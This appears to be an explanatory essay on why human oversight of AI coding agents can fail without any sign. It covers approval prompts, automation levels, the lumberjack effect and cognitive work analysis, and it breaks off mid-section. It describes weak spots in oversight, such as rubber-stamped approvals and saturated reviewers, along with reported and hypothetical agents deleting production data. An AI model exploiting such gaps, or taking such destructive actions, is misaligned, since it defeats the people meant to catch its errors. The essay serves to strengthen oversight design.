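# Finding the hidden dependencies that make human oversight of AI agents fail

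## What human oversight relies on, and how it can fail without a sign

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person monitors the agent and intervenes so that its failures do little or no harm. In its most familiar form, the agent asks a person to approve an action before taking it. For example, an engineer tells a coding agent to repair a project that no longer builds. The agent reads two files, then stops and asks for approval to run a command that would delete a folder. The engineer recognises the folder's name, or thinks they do, clicks yes and goes back to another window.

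An approval prompt stops an AI agent until a person allows or refuses one action. If an engineer allows an agent to delete a folder, a manager who checks the log later will see that a human approved the deletion. The log doesn't record whether the engineer read the command, knew what the folder held, or would have refused if it held anything that mattered, but the approval protects the project only if all three are true.

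### What an overseer does, and from where

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to do things such as run commands or edit files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into real actions and can hold an action back until someone approves it.

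A human overseer has to monitor what the agent does, judge whether it is right and safe, intervene if it is not, and reverse any damage already done. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, counts oversight as effective only when it reduces the risk sufficiently. According to the report, this requires the overseer to have epistemic access (the ability to find out what is going on), causal power (the ability to change it), self-control and fitting intentions. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out, the Act does not specify how overseers will keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

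The person overseeing a coding agent is usually also its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that this is demanding, because the user has to pursue their own goal while assessing the agent's step at every prompt as an expert would and foreseeing where it leads.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes kinds of human oversight by what happens when the person does nothing. Someone who approves each action is a gate, because the agent waits for their approval. Someone who watches and can stop the agent is a switch, because the agent carries on unless they intervene. Reviewing finished work can be either kind. The reviewer is a gate if a change cannot go live without their sign-off. If the change is already live, they can only repair the result or alter what the agent does next time.

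The person also sees different things from each of these positions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one low-level command. A user who approves commands one at a time can miss a bad plan, because forty commands can each look sensible and no single prompt shows the plan they add up to. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, offers a mode in which the user edits and approves the whole plan first and can still interrupt later, partly because users stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

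Both users and products have been moving from approving each action beforehand towards interrupting the agent when needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements in which experienced users let more actions through automatically and also interrupted more often. In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that by August Anthropic had changed the default for individual and team plans, so that an automated check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

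Baum and Laux would use the word "oversight" only for the switch. In their view, a person who must click before anything happens is a working part of the process, and one who clicks without judging is not an overseer at all. They are surely right about the person who clicks without judging. Whether required approval counts as oversight is a matter of vocabulary, since the same person often holds both roles and a gate is a real check when its keeper reads what they approve. Either role is useful only if the person has what it requires.

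### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a paper on people and robots working as teams, offers definitions that also suit human oversight of AI agents. It defines capacity as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an entity must itself have to do an activity competently alone. In the paper's example, a robot that fetches a soda has to know where the refrigerator is and how to pick up a can. It also needs enough battery for the trip and, if somebody wants the drink within 30 seconds, enough speed. Capacity therefore depends on the situation, and the same robot's capacity can change from one day to the next.

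An entity is dependent when it lacks a capacity that the activity requires in a given context, whether or not anyone is available to supply it. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties use to manage such lacks in joint activity. These relationships are hard if the job cannot go ahead without them, and soft if they only make it go better, as when a colleague says "watch your step".

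Remedies create dependencies of their own. Johnson and colleagues take the case of a blind person with a guide dog. The person cannot see the way and the dog makes up for that, but now somebody has to direct the dog, a need that did not exist before the dog came. Oversight has the same structure. An agent is not reliable enough to delete folders unwatched, so an organisation puts a person beside it. That person must now read the command, know the project, stay alert to the one prompt in a great many that matters, and answer before the delay costs too much. No one needed those capacities until somebody drew a reviewer into the process diagram, and drawing the reviewer did not supply them. (Johnson and colleagues also turned their definitions into a working tool, the interdependence table, which lists each required capacity and who can provide it.)

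A hidden dependency is a capacity that oversight relies on but that nobody has checked the overseer has, and its absence does not show in routine operation. It need not be a fault yet, since the engineer may know the project thoroughly. If the engineer does not, the result is silent failure, in which oversight has stopped catching faults while every outward sign, such as completed approvals, stays normal.

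### Why nothing shows

Suppose an engineer oversees four coding agents that together produce 200 approval prompts a day, and one prompt in 2,000 would do serious harm if approved. (These numbers are invented.) On about nine days in ten, no harmful prompt comes up. On those days, an engineer who reads every command and one who clicks yes without looking leave the same record of 200 approvals and no incidents.

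A longer record hardly helps distinguish a careful overseer from a careless one. If *f* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* is the share of those that the overseer catches, and the overseer refuses nothing else, the approval rate is 1 − *fd*. With *f* at 0.0005, a perfect overseer approves 99.95 percent of prompts and a useless one approves 100 percent. Over twenty working days, that is a difference of two refusals in 4,000 prompts, and it disappears as soon as either engineer refuses a few harmless commands out of personal preference. A high approval rate, such as the 97 percent that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, is therefore consistent with both careless reviewing and careful reviewing of an agent that rarely errs.

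Some harm reveals that oversight failed, but a wrong rounding rule or a password copied into a log file can sit for months before anyone traces it to the click that approved it. Reid and colleagues observe that publicly reported failures are mostly dramatic, such as a coding agent deleting a live production database, while no one collects the subtle failures that organisations find internally. They also describe "oversight saturation", in which requests for review outgrow the reviewers' ability to consider them, and warn that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

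Asking the overseers does not settle the question either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they worked with coding agents on tasks that contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. The study is small, but it gives managers reason not to rely on visible effort or sincere confidence, which they would naturally trust. To tell the two engineers apart, someone has to give them a case whose right answer is already known.

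### Four ways a capacity can be missing

Human oversight may rely on an ability that people never had. Nobody can follow four conversations at once across a dinner table, and training does not change that much. An engineer whose four agents all write at the same time has the same problem, and a designer who expects the engineer to follow them all is wrong about what people can do.

Other capacities fade within hours. A driver who set off alert may, by the third hour on an empty motorway, look at the road without taking it in. Rest restores the capacity, so the decline is easy to overlook. An overseer who does very well on a test at nine in the morning may miss a harmful prompt at four in the afternoon.

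Skills and knowledge decay over months. Someone who spoke decent French at school and has not used it since will often discover the loss only when they arrive in France. Similarly, an engineer who used to write this code and now only approves it may not notice any lost skill until they need it.

Finally, the role can deny an overseer time, access or authority that they would otherwise have. A passenger in the front seat may see the lorry ahead braking and know what to do, but has no brake pedal. Similarly, an overseer may have only five seconds for each prompt in the queue, or no access to the files that would show what a command affects. They may also lack the authority to intervene. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its tools and roll back its actions, since otherwise people "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene". Johnson and colleagues treat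 authority as a relationship between parties and reserve "capacity" for what is inherent in one of them. The distinction makes little difference to an overseer who cannot act, and a designer has to look for gaps in both.

The right repair depends on which of these has happened. A driving course would not help the passenger, nor would a rest break help someone who has forgotten French.

An overseer can have skill, time and authority and still defer to the machine, a well-known failing that doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. Gan and Gan treat it as a separate problem from an expert losing track of the current situation or a reviewer's competence deteriorating. They also cite research in which even experts deferred, and in which training and instructions did not prevent it. On that evidence, deference seems more like a general human limitation than a personal lapse, and designers would do well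 to plan for it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how a job can deprive people of the abilities it requires, and it predates AI agents by forty years. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about operators in process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

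The argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought given to support. In practice, the operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

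Taking over requires skill, and skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator may lose this skill after a long period of only monitoring. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than average.

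It also requires knowledge of how the process generally behaves and of the plant's current state. People develop general knowledge of the process only through use and feedback, retain little from classroom teaching without practice, and can recall what they know readily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time and must act on minimal information.

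Bainbridge also argues that monitoring is hard. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers used to make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have a similar weakness, because people can approve an action without noticing what it is.

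The most severe problem is that the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then asked the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. No one can check the decisions in real time, so the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable at a more general level. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Ironically, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

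Bainbridge's paper is a reasoned argument that draws on the studies of its day. It gives a figure for how long attention lasts, about half an hour, but none for how fast skill and knowledge decay. Some of the argument does not transfer to AI agents. For example, the manual skill needed to steady a chemical process has no obvious counterpart in approving commands. Bainbridge also allows that a system can shut down when doing so is simple and cheap. An engineer can usually pause a coding agent with little disruption, though pausing it cannot undo a leaked password. The points about knowledge and attention transfer better, and Mitchell and colleagues apply them directly to agents, arguing that the more an agent does, the less its overseer follows the work and practises doing it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's term "irony" to the usual remedies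 of training, procedures and design, each of which can worsen the problem it was supposed to solve.

Claude Code's auto mode is a small current example. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the person for approval. An engineer who has seen no prompts all afternoon then has to approve or reject commands in a session where the check has repeatedly blocked the agent, and must first work out what the agent has been doing.

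## Deciding what to leave to the person: the dispute over function allocation

Anyone who pairs a person with an AI agent decides which parts of a job each will do. Human factors researchers, who study how well work and equipment suit people, call this decision function allocation and have argued about it for 75 years. For example, "the agent writes the code and the engineer approves it" is an allocation. It assumes that the engineer is able to approve the code, and much of the argument is about where such assumptions come from.

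### Fitts's list

The classic answer came from air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), in which ten authors considered how people and machines should share the work of guiding aircraft. They included eleven statements about which of the two did what better at the time:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
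|---|---|
| noticing very faint light or sound | reacting quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| recognising patterns in light or sound | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and working flexibly | holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| remembering a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
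| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgement | |

In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) explain that the list, read literally, gives designers a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and give the person everything else. They cite a 1997 review reporting that practitioners still used the list, or a variant of it, more than any other method.

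Engineers often follow a cruder rule: automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. This left Bainbridge's plant operators mostly with monitoring, which the list does not include among people's strengths. A person who can hear a very faint sound may still be unable to keep listening for it all night.

On the page after their list, Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one breaks down. They argued that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill, and wanted human tasks to be active so that people would stay alert. Later designers remembered the list far better than these warnings. De Winter and Dodou point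 out that the warnings are largely the ironies that Bainbridge described three decades later.

The table has become dated, a possibility its creators allowed for when they wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would eventually build. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once considered uniquely human. They suggest that the old comparison between people and machines may no longer have a role in allocating tasks.

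If an organisation gave every function to whichever party did it better, a strong coding agent would leave the engineer very little to do. The engineer stays to oversee the agent because agents still make damaging mistakes and somebody has to answer for them, but that does not mean the engineer is good at finding those mistakes.

### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list assigns each function entirely to either the person or the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the condensed version that most later researchers use. The right-hand column below illustrates each level with an invented coding agent.

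| Level | What the computer does | A coding agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help | the engineer repairs the build alone |
| 2 | offers every option | lists all the repairs it can find |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | lists the three most promising repairs |
| 4 | suggests one | proposes a repair, which the engineer carries out |
| 5 | acts if the person approves | shows an approval prompt and waits |
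| 6 | allows limited time for a veto, then acts | starts a 30-second countdown |
| 7 | acts, then always informs the person | makes the repair and sends a report |
| 8 | informs the person only if asked | keeps a log for anyone who opens it |
| 9 | informs the person only if it decides to | reports what it considers important |
| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person | makes the repair and reports nothing |

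Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension in 2000. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and noted that each can be automated to a different level. A coding agent repairing a build might read the error messages, work out that an old folder is causing the trouble, decide to delete the folder and run the command. An approval prompt comes between the third and fourth stages, after the agent has completed the first three without the engineer.

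The person who approves an agent's action is "in the loop" only near its end, and often knows nothing about the earlier stages except what the agent has passed on.

### What each control assumes about the person

At level 5, the agent waits for approval. If the engineer is at lunch, the project only loses an hour. The designer assumes that an engineer who answers can judge the action from what the prompt shows, or will find out more before deciding.

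At level 6, silence counts as consent, so the designer is also assuming that somebody is watching. Suppose that the engineer's four agents take 200 actions, spread evenly over an eight-hour day, and that the engineer has 30 seconds to object to each one. While the engineer is in a one-hour meeting, 25 actions go ahead unreviewed. Under an approval rule, those 25 would have waited. Moving one step up the scale, from approval to veto, therefore changes the effect of an overseer's absence from delay to risk.

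Johnson and colleagues found a gap in the original description of this part of the scale. In that description, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that the person is monitoring the computer while it works. But stopping is not among the functions that Sheridan and Verplank listed, which are requesting options, getting them, selecting, approving, starting and telling. The description doesn't state the person's duty to monitor either, so Johnson and colleagues had to infer it from the fact that only the person can make requests and only the computer can report.

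Level 7 depends on the assumption that a report will arrive while the person can still act on it. This holds for an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, provided the engineer reads the report and knows how to restore the file, but it fails for an email to a customer. The assumption is less safe when agents pass work to other agents, because such delegation shortens the time between a failure and its consequences, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They conclude that no one can assume human oversight "from the mere presence of an operator".

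Levels 8 and 9 rely on somebody knowing when information matters. At level 8, the engineer has to suspect a problem before asking about it. At level 9, the agent decides what to report, so it will probably leave out any mistake it has not recognised.

One product can operate at several levels. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, moves down to level 5 whenever it goes back to asking for approval.

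### The case against dividing work into parts

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject allocating functions with lists like Fitts's, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at". They say such lists treat people and machines as interchangeable parts, so that a designer can hand a function from one to the other without changing the rest of the job. Other researchers call this mistake the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods argue instead that automation changes the work itself, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it.

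When a manager gives an agent the job of writing a piece of software, and the engineer who used to write, review and release it still does the reviewing, the review becomes harder, even though the process diagram changes only in who writes the code. The engineer reviewed well partly because writing the code had taught them how it worked, and they no longer learn this as part of the job. They also have new work, such as giving instructions, comparing the agent's summary with what it did and, if there are several agents, keeping track of what each one is doing.

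Dekker and Woods would replace the question "who does what?" with "How do we make them get along together?" That is a better question for designing a working day, but it is less helpful for an urgent decision about whether an agent may delete files. Hollnagel and Dekker extend the criticism to the remedies that came from the same programme. Fitts favoured training, design and automation, and in their reading all three served partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines he had compared them with.

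More narrowly, Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers applied Sheridan and Verplank's levels to whole jobs, although the table's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". No single level describes the work of a coding agent that may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, many of them at the same time as other agents' steps.

A higher level of automation does not always mean that the computer has more control. At level 3, the computer narrows the options, which gives it a good deal of power if the person has no other way of learning what the options were. An engineer who picks from an agent's three suggested repairs cannot choose a safer fourth that the agent left out. Johnson and colleagues also note that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The driverless cars in a US military research agency's road race drove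 the course without help, but could not have gone out for groceries. Johnson and colleagues propose that designers use an interdependence table to examine how each party depends on the other.

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers who study flight decks, kept the idea of allocation and asked what a sound one has to satisfy. Their 2014 review sets out five requirements:

1. Each party can perform every function it receives.
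2. Each party can perform all of its functions together.
3. The teamwork that the division creates is reasonable.
4. The division suits the way the work changes over time.
5. The division results from deliberate design decisions.

Approval roles often meet the first requirement but fail the second. An engineer who needs two minutes to judge an approval prompt properly can manage one, but 200 would take six hours and forty minutes. The fifth requirement rules out giving people whatever tasks are left over after automation, because nobody chose those tasks.

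Dividing work between a person and automation can also separate authority from responsibility. The automation may have authority to carry out a function while a person must answer for the result. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied such mismatches for NASA, and Eric Johnson reported the work in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*. The researchers simulated an airliner's arrival and approach under four divisions of work between pilot and automation, from highly automated to mostly manual, and counted the monitoring that mismatches added. This was one of eight measures. Others included workload, interruptions by the automation and how predictable the pilot's work remained.

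Counting this monitoring also works well for AI agents. If an agent is allowed to merge changes without approval but an engineer is responsible for them, the engineer has to monitor the agent, and nobody has scheduled time for that work. A designer can remove this mismatch between authority and responsibility by making the agent wait for approval or by agreeing that the engineer is not responsible for those changes. Otherwise, the engineer needs time to monitor the agent.

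### The case for lists and levels

David Kaber and Mica Endsley each published a defence of levels of automation in 2018. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert report on research needs, summarises their case and sides with them, though Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it. Kaber and Endsley argue that levels make the vague term "semi-autonomous" definite by showing how a person and a machine can share control of a given function. Levels also let researchers vary the amount of automation in an experiment and measure how workload and performance respond. They reject the criticism that levels are static, because nothing requires the level to stay fixed. They also argue that designers have to decide how much to automate, whether or not they like the vocabulary.

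That last point is hard to rebut because someone will set the agent's permissions, and each permission sets a level of automation for one kind of action. A designer who refuses to discuss levels will still choose them, probably by accepting the product's defaults.

Some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had first defined levels for their pilots in a simple hierarchy. After some experience the airlines dropped it, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that do not fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker described two well-known sets of levels and asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.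 In support of levels, Kaber cites the engineering body SAE, which adopted them for automated driving.

Coding agents resemble the aircraft here. An engineer might let an agent edit any file, require approval for shell commands and block network access. No single level describes that agent, but it still makes sense to assign a level to each kind of action.

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers have already automated. They find the theory plausible, simple and broadly accurate, since engineers do tend to automate what machines do better. They also object that the alternatives, which emphasise cooperation and complementary strengths, are difficult to test and do not specify whether to automate a given function. But they say explicitly that the list, understood as a theory, is not meant to guide engineering decisions. Their defence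 therefore does not support assigning monitoring to a person because the list, or what is left after applying it, seems to put it there. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

No later method has settled the dispute by calculation. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed work on function allocation since 1983 and found that many of the methods are still qualitative and descriptive.

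### What happens when the automation fails

The main evidence that levels predict something useful is a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, counting a higher level or a later stage as a higher degree. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by result, recording a tie where the difference was not statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

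| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. More automation went with better routine performance and a somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance once people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The results for workload and situation awareness are weak, since both are borderline statistically significant. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

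The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern. This is the finding most relevant to AI agents, which choose actions all the time, but the results for the individual experiments show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and Manzey, who also worked on the meta-analysis, co-wrote both. Two experiments are enough to take the boundary seriously, but not to establish the −0.90 figure.

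Better displays might reduce the problems that arise when automation fails. NASA teaching slides state that transparency, meaning that people can see what the automation is doing, has this effect. The meta-analysis looked for an effect of display design and found none, although according to the paper there was too little data to rule one out.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled people doing real jobs. They note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In those four, most of the relationships that the researchers could calculate were zero. Exceptions included a study of airline pilots, in which routine performance improved with automation, and the experiment with military personnel, in which it got worse.

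They then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with a computerised system that helped them follow each procedure. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

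Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The failure in the experiment was a valve that would not close, while the system that helped the crews kept working. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effect occurs in control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their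 sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve matters most for human oversight of AI agents. A good assistant may well help a crew find a fault in the plant. But when an engineer approves an agent's commands, the likely source of a fault is the agent itself, so the nuclear result offers little reassurance.

The meta-analysis does not closely match the engineer's situation either. Its figure for performance after a failure comes from complete breakdowns that forced people to do the task by hand again. A coding agent more often keeps working and does something wrong that looks right. The meta-analysis counted people's failure to notice wrong advice only as an indirect sign of poor situation awareness, and the evidence on situation awareness was mixed. An organisation will learn more about whether its overseers catch such errors by testing them than by choosing a side in this dispute.

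### Writing the role

A defender of levels would say that the description of an oversight role should give a level for each kind of action. The engineer's four agents might edit files inside the project freely and report afterwards, but wait for approval before deleting anything or using the network. For changes to the payment system, the engineer might choose the approach before an agent begins. That last rule follows the advice to keep people involved in choosing actions. Only two experiments support the advice, but the rule adds little work if the designer reserves it for the few changes where a mistake would be serious.

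A critic would start with the engineer's working day and ask what the engineer learned by writing the code that they will not learn by approving it, which new tasks the agents have created, and when the engineer will do them. The answers lead to provisions that no level specifies, such as a control that halts all four agents at once, an hour each morning to read what changed, and the right to refuse a command without justifying the delay. A critic would also check that the engineer is not held responsible for actions they had no practical way to prevent.

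The two approaches give different advice when the engineer cannot keep up with the prompts. A designer thinking in levels would let the agents carry out harmless actions without asking, which might remove most of the 200 prompts. A designer following Dekker and Woods would also consider what the engineer loses. The engineer may have relied on the harmless prompts to follow what the agents were doing, and without them would see the few dangerous prompts with no context. Removing the harmless prompts may still be right, but the designer should check whether the engineer can judge the ones that remain.

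Designers have to use levels because the software needs a setting for every kind of action. But a setting specifies only what the agent may do. To find out what the setting requires of the engineer, the designer needs a description of the work that is not based on the current division of labour.

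## Describing the work with cognitive work analysis

Cognitive work analysis is a way of describing a job before anyone decides who will do each part or how. The analyst sets out what the work is for, what the equipment can do, what has to get done and what abilities that takes. For someone designing an oversight role, the most useful result is a list of what a person would have to know to judge an agent's command, whether or not the current overseer knows it.

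### Origins in accident research

The method grew out of research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where Jens Rasmussen led a group supporting the country's plans for nuclear power. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that the group studied the reliability of reactor equipment in the early 1960s and found that accidents still happened when the equipment was extremely reliable. To find out why, the researchers reviewed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. About three-quarters resulted from human error by workers facing a situation that designers had not foreseen and procedures did not cover. The researchers concluded that in nearly all cases the workers could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

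That conclusion benefits from hindsight, because an investigator who knows the cause can easily pick out the reading that would have revealed it. But it drew the group's attention to what people need to know, as well as the steps they should follow.

In the 1970s, Rasmussen and a colleague recorded six technicians thinking aloud while they looked for faults in eight kinds of electronic instrument. The technicians kept shifting their attention between what the equipment was for and how its parts worked, and between the whole machine and single components. One of them started with a computer that could not communicate with its tape or disk and ended at a transistor that looked burnt. Each technician took a different route, but the researchers could plot all the routes on the same diagram of the equipment.

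Rasmussen published the first book on the method in 1986, and Kim Vicente's 1999 book set out the five phases that most analysts now use. Neelam Naikar, a researcher at Australia's defence science organisation, has since written practical guidance for the method and extended it from designing displays to designing teams.

### Why constraints instead of a procedure

Cognitive work analysis records constraints, which Naikar defines as limits on behaviour that people must respect if the system is to perform effectively. Many ways of working may be acceptable within those limits. The result is closer to a map than to a procedure, which is like a list of directions. A map takes longer to draw and doesn't specify a route, but it still helps when a road closure makes the directions unusable.

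One reason to prefer constraints is that competent people depart from procedures. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, cite a field study of a large American fire department. A standing rule there forbade crews to approach a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described crews using that approach as their main tactic in one case. The department accepted such improvisation if it served the department's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone.

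Another reason is that a description of how people work today goes out of date when their tools change. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), which Naikar co-wrote, considers this a particular problem for AI, because people have little experience of working with it and the technology keeps changing. A careful account of how an engineer reviews this year's coding agent may not fit next year's, while the effects of deleting a customer from the company's database change much more slowly.

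Letting workers adapt freely within limits has a drawback for oversight. An engineer who falls behind and starts approving commands in batches is also adapting. The analysis rules out batch approval only if the analyst's written limits include the requirement that someone or something establish what a command will do before it reaches live data.

### One engineer and four agents

The engineer who oversees four coding agents needs fixed numbers from here on. They are all invented, and they replace the earlier ones.

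The agents can change the company's shared code repository and its production database, which holds live customer records. Each agent submits 30 actions an hour for the engineer to check. Together they submit 120 an hour, or 720 in a six-hour working day. A proper check takes 45 seconds, and the engineer has 15 minutes of each hour free for checking. One action in 1,000 would do serious harm, so on average the engineer receives between three and four dangerous actions in a five-day week.

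*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists altered data and deleted files among the failures that can result when the way an agent pursues a goal drifts from what its user wanted.

Suppose one of the four agents, told to speed up a slow page, asks to delete the accounts of customers who have not logged in for two years. The command is short, contains no error and matches the agent's summary. But this database automatically deletes a customer's invoices along with the account, and the company has to keep those invoices for the tax authorities.

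### The setting: work domain analysis

Work domain analysis describes the setting of the work, regardless of who works there or what they happen to be doing. Its main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which has five levels. Moving up from any entry shows why it matters, and moving down shows what makes it possible. A small one for the engineer might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | The repository and the database |
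|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | what the system is for | customers can order and pay; the company can account for every sale |
| Abstract function | values, priorities and laws that people have to balance | complete records, uninterrupted service, privacy, fast improvement |
| Generalised function | the general activities that serve the purpose | changing and releasing code, storing orders, keeping accounts, recovering from mistakes |
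| Physical function | what each piece of equipment does | the repository keeps earlier versions; the database deletes at once, invoices included; a backup runs every night |
| Physical form | the particular objects, their location and condition | the repository, the live database, a test copy with a very similar name, last night's backup |

The agent's command acts on the live database, at the bottom of the table. One level up, the database also deletes the invoices. This damages the company's accounts and leaves its records incomplete, and the company needs complete records to account for every sale. The agent was pursuing fast improvement, which is also on the list of values, but neither the command nor the summary shows the conflict between the two values.

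A plain task list for the same job might have three steps: read the command, compare it with what the agent was told to do, and approve or refuse it. The engineer could carry out all three conscientiously and still approve the deletion. The list is accurate, but it leaves out that the decision depends on knowing how this database handles deletions. If nobody has checked that the engineer knows this, that knowledge is a hidden dependency.

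The hierarchy also shows where checking is most valuable. The engineer can usually undo a bad edit in the repository, because it keeps earlier versions. But after a bad deletion from the database at four in the afternoon, the company may have to restore last night's backup and lose at least the day's orders.

The agents are part of the setting, so the analyst must decide how to model them. Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the Representation of Automation Using a Work Domain Analysis*, modeled an automatic camera and gave its automated components their own hierarchies. They suggest that this can reveal what users need to know about the automation. A separate hierarchy for a coding agent would include the passwords it holds and the tables it can read, and might show that this agent has never had access to the invoices.

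### What has to happen, how, and who could do it

Control task analysis covers what must be done in recurring situations, still without specifying who does it. Analysts often use a template called the decision ladder, which runs from noticing that something needs attention, through working out what is happening and what might follow, to choosing an action and carrying it out. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* treats the steps as questions about the setting, which people or machines may answer in any order and sometimes skip.

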